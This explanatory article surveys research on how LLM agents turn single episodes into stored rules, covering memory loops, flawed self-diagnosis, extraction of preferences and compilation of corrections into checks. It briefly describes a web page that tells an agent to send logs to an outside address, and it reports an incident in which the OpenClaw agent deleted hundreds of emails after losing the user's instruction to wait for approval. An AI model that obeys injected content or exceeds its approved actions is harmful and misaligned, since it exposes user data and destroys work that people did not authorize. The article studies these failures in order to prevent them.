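# When an AI agent should turn one experience into a standing rule

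## What it means for an agent to turn an experience into a rule

A language-model agent is a large language model running in a loop with tools. It reads a task, picks an action such as running a command or opening a web page, reads the result, and picks again until it finishes. At each step, the model can consider only what fits in its context window, the limited stretch of text it reads before acting. That text is gone when the session ends, and the model's weights don't change, so the next session starts blank unless part of the first was saved to a file or database that later sessions read. That file or database is the agent's persistent memory.

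Persistent memory lets one episode (one complete task or conversation) affect later ones. The agent may keep only a note that something happened, or it may keep a standing rule, which is stored text or code that changes how it acts from then on. Promotion is the step that puts a rule into force. Until then, the rule is a candidate.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to deploy a web application. The deployment fails, so the agent clears a build cache and tries again, and this time it succeeds. During the session, the user also types "skip the tests this time", and a web page the agent opens while looking into the error tells readers to send their logs to an outside address. The agent could draw three rules from this session. It could learn from the outcome to clear the cache before deploying, from the user's words to skip the tests, and from outside content to send logs to that address.

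Most people would see at once that the user meant the second for one occasion and that the third should never have been a candidate. The first is harder to judge. Stale files in the cache may have caused the failure, or a server may have been down for a minute and any second attempt would have worked.

### How a stored item reaches a later task

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading, and gives it a compact form. The action at step t is

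aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Here the model π chooses an action from the current input xₜ, the items that a retrieval function R pulls out of memory Mₜ for that input, and the current goals gₜ. Afterwards the memory changes:

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

The update function U takes the old memory, the input, the action, the environment's response oₜ and any reward-like signal rₜ. A bad entry changes the agent's actions, and those actions supply the material for the next entry, which is why Du warns that one bad write can pollute the memory for many steps.

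In the deployment example, the loop starts when the agent writes "clearing the cache fixed the deployment" at the end of the session. The line goes into a file or a searchable database, where the software may merge it with older entries about deployments. A week later, a new deployment task begins, a search finds the line, and the software pastes it into the context window. The model reads it alongside the task and may or may not clear the cache. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) divides this loop into six steps (capture, extract, consolidate, store, retrieve, inject) and adds that entries can have several authors: the agent, a user, another agent, or an organization publishing rules for all its agents. Once an entry is back in the context window as plain text, the text may not show who wrote it.

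Most versions of this loop lack a validation stage. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents whose behavior depends on earlier sessions, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) propose quarantining each new entry until a check confirms that its source is trustworthy and its authority is still current. They call this stage "the missing gate" because an ordinary database of searchable text puts whatever it receives straight into use. More generally, a gate is any check that a candidate must pass before promotion.

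### From raw trace to general rule

Stored items differ in how much of the original episode they preserve. *Experience Compression Spectrum* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places them on a single axis with four levels. The approximate ratios come from the paper, and the right-hand column applies each level to the failed deployment.

| Level | Compression | What the item keeps | The deployment at this level |
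|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Raw trace | 1:1 | The complete log | Every command, error message and reply |
| 1. Episodic memory | 5–20× | What happened | "March 12: deployment failed, then succeeded on the second try, after a cache clear" |
| 2. Procedural skill | 50–500× | How to act in a class of situations | "To deploy: clear the cache, build, run the tests, push, check the site" |
| 3. Declarative rule | 1,000× or more | A principle for decisions | "Always reset to a clean state before retrying" |

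Each higher level applies to more situations but includes less of the evidence. The Level 1 entry still mentions a second try, so a careful reader could wonder whether the cache mattered, but the Level 3 entry gives the reader no reason to wonder.

An agent still has a strong practical reason to compress its experience. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a thousand episodes, at about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word), take up 500,000 tokens, which the agent has to search at every decision. The same experience takes up about 5,000 tokens as skills and 500 as rules.

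Facts and preferences don't fit this axis perfectly. Du gives the example of a user who corrects the date format on January 5, January 12 and February 1. The three episodic records may then become one general record, "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". Du considers when to make this change the hard question, and most systems answer it with crude heuristics.

*SoK*, a survey of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), defines a skill more precisely, as having four parts: a condition under which it applies, a policy for what to do, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which the agent can call it. The usual early example is Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft and saved its working code for reuse. A hasty lesson tends to lack the first part. For example, "clear the cache" is a policy that would become a decent skill with the condition "when the build reports outdated files",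 but one successful retry doesn't supply that condition.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed more than twenty systems in April 2026 and found Level 3 almost empty. None of the systems derived general rules from experience automatically, though hundreds of thousands of developers were writing such rules by hand in instruction files for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md. The systems also couldn't move an item up a level as evidence accumulated, or back down when a rule proved too abstract. Zhang and colleagues recommend promoting an item "only when evidence warrants", but don't say how much evidence is enough.

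Researchers disagree about whether compression improves performance. Zhang and colleagues collect results in its favor, and the largest is a 68.5-point gain for learned skills over retrieved trajectories on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. But *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested three models on three benchmarks, including ALFWorld. In seven of the nine pairings of model and benchmark, an agent that retrieved its raw trajectories beat one that retrieved its own inferred rules and summaries. In the other two, the scores differed by about one point or less.

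The likeliest explanation is the quality of the compression. On a benchmark called SkillsBench, curated skills raised success rates by 16.2 points, while skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3, according to Jiang and colleagues. (Zhang and colleagues give the second figure as zero. Either way the agents' own skills didn't help.)

### Why a rule is different from a record

A model can weigh a record as evidence. After reading "A cache clear preceded a successful deployment on March 12", it can still notice that today's error message concerns an expired password. A rule such as "Always clear the cache before deploying" is an instruction, and models are trained to follow instructions. Ding and colleagues similarly distinguish stored facts, which the agent reasons over, from stored preferences, which it applies. A skill goes further than a rule because calling it acts directly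 through the agent's tools.

*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) compares five memory designs on 71 test scenarios in which an agent receives corrections while working on one company and then handles a request about another. With the simplest design, which retrieved chunks of old transcripts, the agent complied with the earlier corrections 55% of the time. With the most elaborate, which compiled the corrections into explicit directives, each beginning with the word RULE, it complied 95% of the time.

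That result can't be credited to wording alone, because each design added several things at once, including when and where the text appeared. The fourth design is better evidence for the effect of wording, because it supplied directives and raw corrections side by side. The agent followed the directives reliably but often ignored the corrections, even though the corrections came from people and the directives came from an automatic analysis of tool errors. It is uncertain how far this carries over to other models. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that the phrasing of an obligation can shift compliance by tens of points, and that which phrasings have an effect differs between models.

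Vahdat and Vaezipoor also tried attaching a one-sentence reason to each directive. Compliance stayed flat or fell slightly, because the model considered the reason and sometimes overrode the rule. They treat this as a drawback, and it is one when the rule is correct. But when the rule is mistaken, a reason gives the model a chance to notice the mistake, which a bare directive does not. Their own results include a case of the damage a mistaken rule can do. In a scenario about keeping a correction within its proper scope, the agent with no memory succeeded, while three of the five memory designs scored zero and a fourth scored 40%.

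Rules also affect what evidence an agent collects later. *CaliMem* (2026) describes an agent that searches for better data-processing configurations and stores its measurements separately from its conclusions. The agent accurately recorded that a step called rebalancing had lowered performance once, but it concluded that rebalancing was generally ineffective. It therefore never tried the step again and could not get a contrary result. The cache rule would instead fill the log with apparent confirmation, because once an agent clears the cache before every deployment, every successful deployment follows a cache clear.

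Wang and colleagues call the general pattern error reproduction. A faulty rule guides an agent's actions, the agent stores a record of those actions, and it later infers the same faulty rule from that record. Deleting the rule doesn't break the cycle, because the records it influenced remain. Their alternative is to keep the records, write new guidance for each task, and discard it afterwards. This did best in seven of their nine pairings of model and benchmark. Discarding rules doesn't explain all of the gain, because the system also learned to choose among several ways of using old records. Their direct evidence for error reproduction is a set of correlations between earlier and later rules. The result still matters for deciding whether to turn an episode into a rule, because an agent can instead learn from the episode by looking it up again. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), a study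 of agents that learn as they go, also includes this option in one of the memory designs it compares.

### False promotion and missed promotion

A false promotion puts a wrong or overly broad rule into force. The term comes from *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026). A missed promotion is the opposite error, rejecting a rule that would have helped. Never proposing the rule has the same effect.

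In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of AI alignment at Meta, experienced something close to the second error. She asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to go through her inbox and suggest what to delete, and told it not to act until she said so. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue explained that this had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its own history to make room, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents. VelvetShark's *openclaw memory masterclass* points out that the instruction existed only in the chat because nobody had saved it to a file. Afterwards the agent turned this one episode into a standing rule, probably a good one, which it wrote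 into its own memory file: show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute.

A policy that promotes fewer unsafe memories tends to promote fewer safe ones too. Qi and colleagues had people label 120 candidate memories from real agent traces, and 67 were labeled safe to store. A loose policy, which checked only source and scope, promoted 66 of the safe candidates and 39 unsafe ones. A strict policy, which also checked whether the supporting observations were independent, promoted 30 safe candidates and one unsafe one. It sent the other 37 safe candidates to human reviewers, along with 46 unsafe ones.

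The same tension appears when an agent uses memories it already has. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of whether stored preferences distort an agent's answers, adding one sentence urging caution improved results by up to 31.6 points where memory conflicted with the evidence. It lowered results by 13 to 21 points where the agent should have used a valid preference. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a similar balance for the whole memory store, where writing too much adds noise to retrieval and writing too little sacrifices long-term capability.

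Where to strike the balance depends on what each error costs. A simple expected-cost calculation makes this concrete. Let p be the probability that the rule is right in a case where it fires, B the benefit when it is right, and H the harm when it is wrong. Promotion pays if pB exceeds (1 − p)H, which is to say if

p > H / (B + H)

Suppose an unnecessary cache clear wastes two minutes and a necessary one saves a ten-minute failed deployment. The threshold is 2/12, or about 17%, so even an uncertain lesson might be worth keeping. Suppose instead that skipping the tests saves five minutes and a broken release wastes ten hours. The agent would need to be more than 99% sure that nothing is broken before skipping them. Sending logs to a stranger doesn't benefit the user at all, so no probability would justify it.

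Three things affect these numbers. The first is the rule's breadth. A rule that covers every project fires more often than one that covers a single repository, which multiplies both gains and losses, and it also meets more situations unlike the original, which lowers p. The second is whether the user can reverse the rule's effects. They can rerun skipped tests, but they can't recall logs that have been sent outside the organization. The third is the power of the agent's tools, since a mistaken rule about deletion does little harm in an agent that can only read files. These correspond to what Ding and colleagues call scope, recoverability and actionability. They argue that the more directly a stored item leads to action, the stronger the guarantees it should need. For example, a mistaken executable skill carries out the error when it runs, while a mistaken written reflection, of the kind the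 2023 system Reflexion kept after failed attempts, may only mislead the agent.

### Where research has concentrated

Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on persistent agents by the stages of memory they cover, counting a work once for each stage. Retrieval came up in 269 works and writing in 200. Validation, the stage where most gates would belong, came up in 87, forgetting in 66, and rollback in 27. Rollback means undoing the decisions that a bad entry caused. Only 72 works considered who or what authorizes a stored item to influence an action.

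They describe this as a scoped map of the literature, not a census. Their search method makes the imbalance more believable, because they devoted most of their search rounds specifically to finding work on governance, rollback, deletion and similar topics, which should have narrowed the gap. The gap is also closing, as the share of works that deal with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

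An agent can fix a wrong stored preference by overwriting it, which may be why rollback is rare. Ding and colleagues accept this explanation where the state is disposable. Overwriting fails for the log-sending rule, because correcting the entry next week does nothing about the logs already sent. The figure of 27 is also generous, since it combines restoring a stored fact, unwinding a half-finished workflow, and reversing effects in the outside world, which is the rarest of the three. None of the 435 works reports how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeds or what resources it takes.

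## Working out what a single episode teaches

Agents can rarely undo the effects of a bad rule, so how a rule is written matters a lot. Usually, at the end of an episode, the software gives a language model the log and the outcome and asks what is worth remembering. The model's answer becomes the candidate rule.

The lesson drawn from an episode usually contains a causal claim, even if it reads like plain advice. The cache rule, for example, assumes that stale files caused the first deployment to fail. If the real cause was a brief server outage, a good check later on might reject the cache rule, but it won't produce the rule that would have helped, which is to wait a minute and try again.

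### Reflexion and the written self-critique

The standard early example of this method is Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues published in 2023. In one task from ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent must put a cool mug in the coffee machine. The agent reads the task and issues commands such as "go to shelf 1" until it finishes or runs out of steps, and the environment reports success or failure. After a failure, the model rereads the log of its attempt and writes a reflection, a short note in ordinary language about what went wrong and what to try next. The software adds the note to memory, resets the household, and runs the agent again with the task description and the stored reflections in its context window.

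If rₜ is the reflection written after attempt t, memory grows by one note per failure:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {rₜ}

Whatever the agent learns is in those notes. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reports that Reflexion solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, while GPT-4 without reflections solved 80%. But those problems come with unit tests, and a failed test shows which input produced the wrong answer. In ALFWorld, the agent finds out at the end only whether it succeeded.

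A Reflexion note also applies only to further attempts at the same task. ExpeL, a successor, pools such lessons into rules for every task and lets the model vote on which ones to keep, so a wrong diagnosis can affect many more tasks.

### When the agent remembers the wrong task

Dixit and colleagues checked the diagnoses in the public logs of the original Reflexion runs. They describe a failure they call memory confabulation, in which an agent stores a false account of its failure and keeps acting on it, even though the correct task description reappears at every reset. Unlike an ordinary hallucination, which may affect only the output that contains it, a confabulated reflection goes back into the context window and influences the next reflection.

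The test for confabulation is narrow because a program had to be able to check it. A reflection counts as confabulated if it doesn't mention the task's target object, such as the mug. This will miss many bad diagnoses, because a reflection can name the mug and still be wrong about why the attempt failed.

Their second measure, the Reflection Repetition Rate (RRR), captures whether the notes have stopped changing:

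RRR = (reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one) / (all reflections after the first)

Two reflections count as near-copies if a standard string comparison scores them at 0.85 or higher. The RRR is the share of an agent's reflections, after the first, that are near-copies of earlier ones. An agent that wrote five reflections, three of them near-copies, has an RRR of 3/4. Dixit and colleagues call an environment (one ALFWorld task in its household) frozen if its RRR is 0.5 or higher.

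The logs covered 134 environments with up to 15 attempts each. The agent failed at least once in 50 of them and so wrote a reflection, and 16 of those 50 were frozen. None of the 121 reflections it wrote in the frozen environments mentioned the correct object. For the task with the cool mug, it wrote 14 reflections in a row about a tomato and a microwave.

Dixit and colleagues then had a small program do part of the diagnosis for the model. The program scanned each log for commands that had received the reply "Nothing happens" and for commands the agent had repeated in a loop. It listed these failures in the prompt, and the model had to explain them. The share of reflections naming the right object rose from 0% to 86% (134 of 156), and the average RRR fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The new prompt also restated the task and asked for exact object names, which probably accounts for part of the rise.

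Better notes didn't lead to many more solved tasks. With the parsed failures, the agent solved 3 of the 16 frozen environments. With its memory wiped before every attempt, it solved 2, both on the first try, where the original runs had needed 7 and 8 attempts. Those two cases are the evidence that the stored notes themselves did harm, but it is thin, because Dixit and colleagues had selected environments where the original runs went badly, and some would do better on a rerun by luck. In the other 14, the agent without memory did not succeed within ten attempts.

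The paper counts none of the 16 environments as solved in the original runs, but it also reports that they took an average of 7.6 attempts to solve and lists a time for each. If those times are right, the agent with confabulated notes solved, within ten attempts, ten tasks that the agent without memory couldn't solve, which is hard to reconcile with the notes being harmful. Zero out of 121 is also a suspiciously uniform result. A mistake in matching logs to task names would produce the same pattern, and the paper describes no check for one.

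The logs also come from an old model, GPT-3.5-turbo. When Dixit and colleagues reran the frozen environments with GPT-4o-mini, itself a 2024 model, all 142 reflections named the correct object, yet the agent solved only 2 of 16. Current agents are therefore unlikely to forget which object the task involves, but they can still be wrong about why they failed.

### Why a verdict doesn't identify the cause

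Suppose an agent takes thirty actions and fails. The label "failed" doesn't show whether the mistake was in action 3 or action 27, or whether any single action was at fault. Identifying one action out of thirty takes about five bits of information (log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9), and a pass/fail label carries at most one. The model has to get the rest from the log and from what it already knows about such tasks. It will nearly always produce an explanation, because it has been prompted for one.

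Feedback on individual steps narrows down the possible causes of a failure. If "Nothing happens" follows action 12, the model can start by examining that action. The mistake may still have come earlier. For example, an attempt to put a mug in the coffee machine at action 12 can fail because the agent didn't pick up the mug at action 3. In the deployment example, a message about outdated files would suggest that the cache was the problem, and a connection timeout would suggest that it wasn't, while "deployment failed" would be consistent with either.

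The old Reflexion logs loosely fit this account. Dixit and colleagues found frozen memory in 17% of the HumanEval problems that needed reflections, where unit tests gave detailed feedback. The rate was 32% in ALFWorld and 82% in WebShop, an online shopping simulation, where the agent got only a verdict. Over half of the reflections in the frozen WebShop cases described a symptom ("I clicked the wrong item") without identifying the size, color or price requirement the agent had violated. But these domains differ in much more than their feedback, and the HumanEval figure represents only 4 of 23 problems.

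Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested diagnosis more directly in *BenchTrace*. They collected 1,821 recorded episodes from six kinds of task, including text adventures, household chores and travel planning. Two AI annotators marked where each failure occurred and what caused it, and a human expert settled disagreements about the failures that mattered most. Huang and colleagues then asked two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, whether each episode contained a failure worth addressing and, if so, at which steps and why.

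GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B both noticed about 94% of the time that something had gone wrong. They had more trouble finding where it went wrong, and the most trouble explaining why. Even when Huang and colleagues supplied the correct steps, GPT-4.1 picked the right type of failure 56% of the time and Qwen3-32B 45%. The models' reflections were right on all three questions in fewer than 30% of episodes.

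Agents seem more likely to repeat a mistake when they have misdiagnosed it. Huang and colleagues gave agents an episode containing a failure, sometimes followed by unrelated ones, and then put them in a situation where they could make the same kind of mistake. For errors confined to a single step, agents avoided the mistake in 48.5% of cases when the model's reflection had been fully correct and in 37.3% otherwise. The published group sizes imply that when the model had located the error but explained it wrongly, agents avoided the mistake only about 21% of the time, well below the 40% for cases where it hadn't located the error.

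This is a correlation, and failures that are easy to explain may also be easy to avoid. The automatic judge that decided whether an agent had avoided a mistake was right only about 82% of the time. Still, the pattern is a reason to be wary of a reflection that quotes the exact step where things went wrong, because the quote makes the explanation look better supported than it is.

### Keeping the evidence attached

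If an agent can't trust a diagnosis when it writes it, it can at least keep what it would need to check the diagnosis later. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called WikiTrace that does this. After each training episode, a model writes up to three lessons. Each lesson states what to do, when it applies, which episode it came from, and whether that episode succeeded. It also links to a summary of why the episode seems to have gone as it did, and to the complete, unaltered log.

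On a new task, the agent starts with all the lessons in its context window. The agent is prompted to open the linked evidence when an action fails, or when a lesson lacks necessary detail, conflicts with another, or comes from a failed episode. It searches the logs with ordinary file tools and can revise the lesson for the current task.

Lee and colleagues designed this after studying failures caused by memory. They collected 355 failures, across five memory systems, on tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs without memory. A language model judge compared the successful and failed runs and traced 52% of the failures to a stored item the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 of these cases. In the rest, the agent had applied a valid item outside its scope (41), misused it (45), or followed it when memory held a better one (28). One wrong rule, written by ExpeL, was that an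 ALFWorld lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The log behind the rule contradicted it, but an agent that saw only the rule couldn't know that.

The main experiment used eight test sets, from Minecraft crafting to retail customer service. The figures below are averages. Regression here is the share of tasks an agent normally solves without memory but fails in a given run.

| Agent | Score | Regression |
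|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (on a rerun) |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons linked to their evidence | 90.2 | 4.5% |

The first regression figure is for an agent without memory, which fails almost a tenth of the tasks it usually completes when it runs them again. Agents are inconsistent, so only some of the failures in the other rows are related to a bad lesson.

Most of the improvement in score came from the lessons. The links added 3.2 points for about 17% more cost per task at test time, and 1.8 points with a second model on three of the test sets. In the text-based worlds, the linked system did better even in runs where the agent never opened a log, so checking evidence doesn't account for all of the gain. The agent reported using 19 to 28% fewer lessons in those runs, perhaps because being told that a lesson may need checking makes an agent choosier. The advantage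 was largest when the agent had a clear reason to check. When it opened the evidence after running into a problem, it led the version with lessons alone by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 when nothing had gone wrong.

WikiTrace puts every lesson into effect without screening it first and leaves the agent to catch the bad ones each time they come up. It never corrects the stored text. A link also can't supply evidence the log doesn't contain, such as whether the cache clear mattered.

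A system can also do the same checking between sessions. In what Anthropic calls dreaming, a model rereads past logs while the agent is idle, and corrects and reorganizes existing notes. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) starts from the problem that an agent must decide what to remember before it knows what comes next. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, a report for the Chinese news site DoNews, describes a case from the study in which Anthropic's model Claude was playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building and then went in circles following its own note. During dreaming, it compared the note with the session log, found the mistake and rewrote the note. It later got past that part of the game.

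A location is easy to correct because the log records where the building was. It is less clear whether dreaming is worth doing in general. *The bitter lesson for agent memory* (Kumar, 2026), a post on the software vendor Hatchery's blog, reports that on strong models dreaming added nothing over letting the agent search its raw logs. That agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that raw records usually beat an agent's own summaries.

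### Advice or a program

A correct diagnosis can still produce a useless note. "Check your assumptions about the build environment" fits the failed deployment, but it wouldn't change what the agent does next time. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measured how much agents' notes help them when the same kind of work comes back.

Continual-ARC uses puzzles from ARC, a test in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output. It presents 25 puzzles eight times each, in bursts with long gaps between them. Every appearance has a new input grid, so an old answer doesn't help, but a solver that remembers the rule has almost no work left to do.

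Feedback costs something. The agent pays one point for each wrong answer and one for each demonstration pair it asks for, up to eight of each, and failing a puzzle costs the full 16. After 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues freeze the memory and test the agent on fresh versions of the same 25 puzzles. They compare its average spending U with the spending U₀ of an identical agent whose memory they wipe before every puzzle:

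S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

An S of 0 means the memory saved nothing, and an S of 1 means the agent solved everything at no cost. An agent that stores the demonstrations it has paid for and replays them for free, without drawing any lesson, scores 0.37 with the small model Qwen3.5-9B and 0.44 with the stronger GLM-5.3 Flash.

Lenton and colleagues tested three harnesses: prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw. A harness is the software that gives a model tools and memory. They ran all three with GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, and also ran prime-agent with the other two models. The table shows S under three sets of instructions.

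| What the agent is told about saving | GPT-6 Luna (three harnesses) | GLM-5.3 Flash (prime-agent) | Qwen3.5-9B (prime-agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the harness's own instructions | No measurable saving | 0.25 | −0.01 |
| Save anything that could help later | 0.42, 0.18 and 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Write, check, save and reuse one program per puzzle | 0.62 to 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

All values below 0.2 are within the range of chance. The first row is striking because the instructions at the start of every session said that puzzles would return with new inputs and that each conversation would start from nothing.

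The table is a limited test of written advice against programs, because the stored files show that the agents often had no relevant written advice to read. With GPT-6 Luna, only hermes-agent saved general advice, and loading it on every return had no effect on spending. Of the other two, openclaw never moved an item into its long-term memory, and prime-agent required the model to mark a note as global, which it never did. GLM-5.3 Flash wrote a rule in words for every puzzle, but prime-agent showed it only six entries, selected before the next puzzle was known, so the right rule appeared on 40 of 154 returns. It is unknown how well those rules would have worked if the agent had reliably seen them.

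The successful instruction also changed several things at once. It told the agent to write a program, check it against the demonstrations, save it in a specified place and reuse it. The check probably matters a great deal, because comparing the program's outputs with the known ones immediately shows the agent whether it read the puzzle correctly. The agent can't test advice like "look for symmetry" this way. The coding agent in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) similarly keeps part of its memory as prose notes and the rest as scripts, and it develops each script by running it on the game's log, inspecting the output and revising.

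Anthropic's results also support checking lessons before storing them, but they partly differ on instructions. 杨 reports that in a test where a model answers database questions and has to learn from its mistakes, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only untested guesses, while Claude Opus 5 stored rules it had verified, along with earlier answers and warnings about traps. In *Pokémon Red*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 memory files in 10,000 steps and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of plans, strategies and tested rules and won four badges. (*8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) gives ten files.) Newer models also play better, so the difference in badges can't be attributed to the notes alone.

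Lorica reports that explicit instructions to read notes, test assumptions and save verified findings raised one older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641, while stronger models often did better with broad goals. But requiring Claude to record only its failures reduced the benefit of memory, according to 杨. Lee and colleagues likewise found that using lessons from both failed and successful episodes worked best, although lessons from failures were more useful than lessons from successes.

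To test how well one program per puzzle generalizes, Lenton and colleagues also ran every agent on 100 puzzles it had never seen. No harness saved a measurable amount on these, even though the training puzzles all draw on one library of 160 basic operations that an agent could in principle have extracted and reused. Qwen3.5-9B did improve, saving 0.29, when they trained its weights to imitate the stronger model.

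Each puzzle also came with an identifier, which ordinary work rarely provides, so the agent always knew which stored program applied. Without an identifier, applying a specific lesson can hurt performance. In *BenchTrace*, when agents playing text adventures were tested on one game right after failing another, every memory method scored lower than an agent with no memory.

A program can sometimes include a check for whether its fix is needed. For the failed deployment, the agent could write a script that clears the cache only if the cached files are older than the source files. It could then run that check on the files from the failed attempt, if it still has them. If the cached files were current, the stale-cache explanation is wrong, and the agent finds this out before saving anything.

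## Telling a one-time instruction from a lasting one

A user can create a standing rule just by asking for one, so an agent that learns from a user's words only has to understand what the user meant. It doesn't need a second episode to confirm an instruction like "From now on, deploy only on weekdays." To learn from an outcome, by contrast, the agent has to work out what caused it.

To tell a one-time instruction from a lasting one, an agent must judge whether the user stated or accepted the rule, whether they meant it to last, and where they meant it to apply. In the deployment example, "skip the tests this time" was clearly for one occasion. If the user had typed "skip the tests, they're slow on this branch", the agent would have to guess whether they meant one deployment, every deployment from that branch, or every slow test. A mistake on any one of the three judgments can lead the agent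 to store a bad rule.

### What an extracted preference can get wrong

In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a test set from real conversations between people and chatbots, for which they needed a reliable list of user preferences. One model extracted the preferences, each with a supporting quote from the user. A model from a different family then checked whether the conversation supported each preference and, separately, whether the stored wording went beyond what was said in the conversation.

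The checker's instructions give the example of a user who once asks the assistant to "rewrite this snippet in ANSI C", an early standard version of the C programming language. If the memory then records that the user prefers C examples in ANSI C, it has the right person and language but has turned one request into a standing preference. The user may only have needed that snippet for an old compiler.

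The checker gives each rejected preference one of six labels. The table's example of a one-off requirement comes from the instructions, and the other examples are invented to match it.

| Label | What went wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Nothing in the conversation supports the preference | The memory records a taste for short variable names, which never came up |
| Attitude flipped | The user expressed the opposite | The user complained about ANSI C, and the memory records that they like it |
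| Wrong object | The user's opinion was about something else | The user praised a compiler, and the memory records praise for the language |
| Not the user's preference | It belongs to the assistant, another person or a fictional character | The assistant recommended ANSI C, and the user never replied |
| One-off requirement | A constraint on one task became a standing preference | "Rewrite this snippet in ANSI C" became "prefers C examples in ANSI C" |
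| Overgeneralized | The preference is real but narrower or weaker than stated | The user likes ANSI C for embedded devices, and the memory says for all programming |

Two human annotators judged 200 of the same cases. They agreed with the checker on 86.0% and 90.5%, and with each other on 93.5%, so a model can do this check almost as consistently as people. A working agent would face harder cases, though. Tan and colleagues had removed conversations that were mostly translation, rewriting or summarizing, because the requirements people state there are usually temporary.

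Even a preference that passes the check can be applied too widely. In one test, a user had asked for help writing a tribute to the guitarist Pat Metheny, and the model was then asked to name one musician to represent a country at a cultural diplomatic event. GPT-5.6 Luna named four different musicians in ten tries without memory, and also four in ten tries with the user's full conversation history. With four of the five memory systems, it named Metheny every time. With the fifth, it named him nine times, including once to represent France, "though he is American".

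Across 1,000 such tests and six models, memory reduced the variety of answers by 34.7% on average compared with the full history. Variety was measured as entropy, which is highest when answers are spread evenly over many options. A simple system that retrieved the original conversations also narrowed the answers, so extraction isn't the only cause. Retrieval probably has this effect partly because it shows the model the preference without the dozens of unrelated conversations that surrounded it. Tan and colleagues concede that people could disagree about whether a given preference should have counted.

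### From a correction to a rule

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step system that makes these judgments whenever a user corrects a coding agent.

1. **Detect.** A model reads the user's message on its own and decides whether it might contain a correction. It leans toward yes, since later steps can still reject the candidate.
2. **Interpret.** The model reads the recent conversation to find out what words like "that" refer to. It notes what the user rejects, what they still accept and what might carry over to other tasks, with exact quotes.
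3. **Judge persistence and scope.** "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is a temporary constraint, so the system doesn't store it. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project immediately, without a second complaint. If the meaning is still unclear, the system looks up to five more excerpts from the session and tries once more. If that fails, it creates no rule.
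4. **Reconcile.** The system compares the candidate with existing rules and then keeps, revises, replaces, splits or adds. If a user who normally wants concise answers says "be detailed this time", the stored rule doesn't change. If they say "from now on, be more detailed", it does. The system removes a requirement only when the user explicitly takes it back.
5. **Compile.** The system tries to write a check that can tell whether the agent followed the rule.

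Compiling a rule has four possible results. If the rule is simple, such as a word limit, a small program checks it. If it takes judgment, a model checks it. If it is clear but can't be checked reliably, it stays in force as written guidance. If its meaning remains ambiguous, it becomes inactive, which means the agent never sees it.

Suppose the user tells the agent to preserve comments in this project that explain why a workaround is needed. The agent later edits a file with the comment "Retry once because the legacy proxy closes idle connections." If the retry is still there but the explanation is gone, a check on the edit fails and the agent has to revise the file. If the agent has only reworded the explanation, the check passes. If the system has no record of the earlier comment, the result is "unknown", which doesn't block anything. Before the check takes effect, the system writes three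 to nine test cases, and a second model labels them without seeing the expected answers. Any disagreement sends the check back for revision.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well the system judged which instructions should last. They used 192 instructions, made by wording 24 behaviors in eight ways each. The system rejected all 48 instructions that applied only to the current task and held back all 24 that described a reusable behavior without making clear when to apply it. It accepted 113 of the 120 lasting instructions, but two judges agreed that it had preserved the behavior, scope and trigger in only 105. The other 15 were missing or distorted. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, held back 18 of the 24 unclear instructions.

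These instructions were easier than real ones in one respect, because the researchers wrote them to differ in these ways. A real correction is more like another example from the paper: "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping." Only the word "again" suggests that this instruction should last.

### Whether the agent follows the rule

Storing the right rule doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it. Zhou and colleagues built 19 tasks from two months of one user's coding sessions, with 29 checks on that user's known preferences. They averaged the results over six models.

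| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a widely used memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Compiled rules, with checks | 70.1% |

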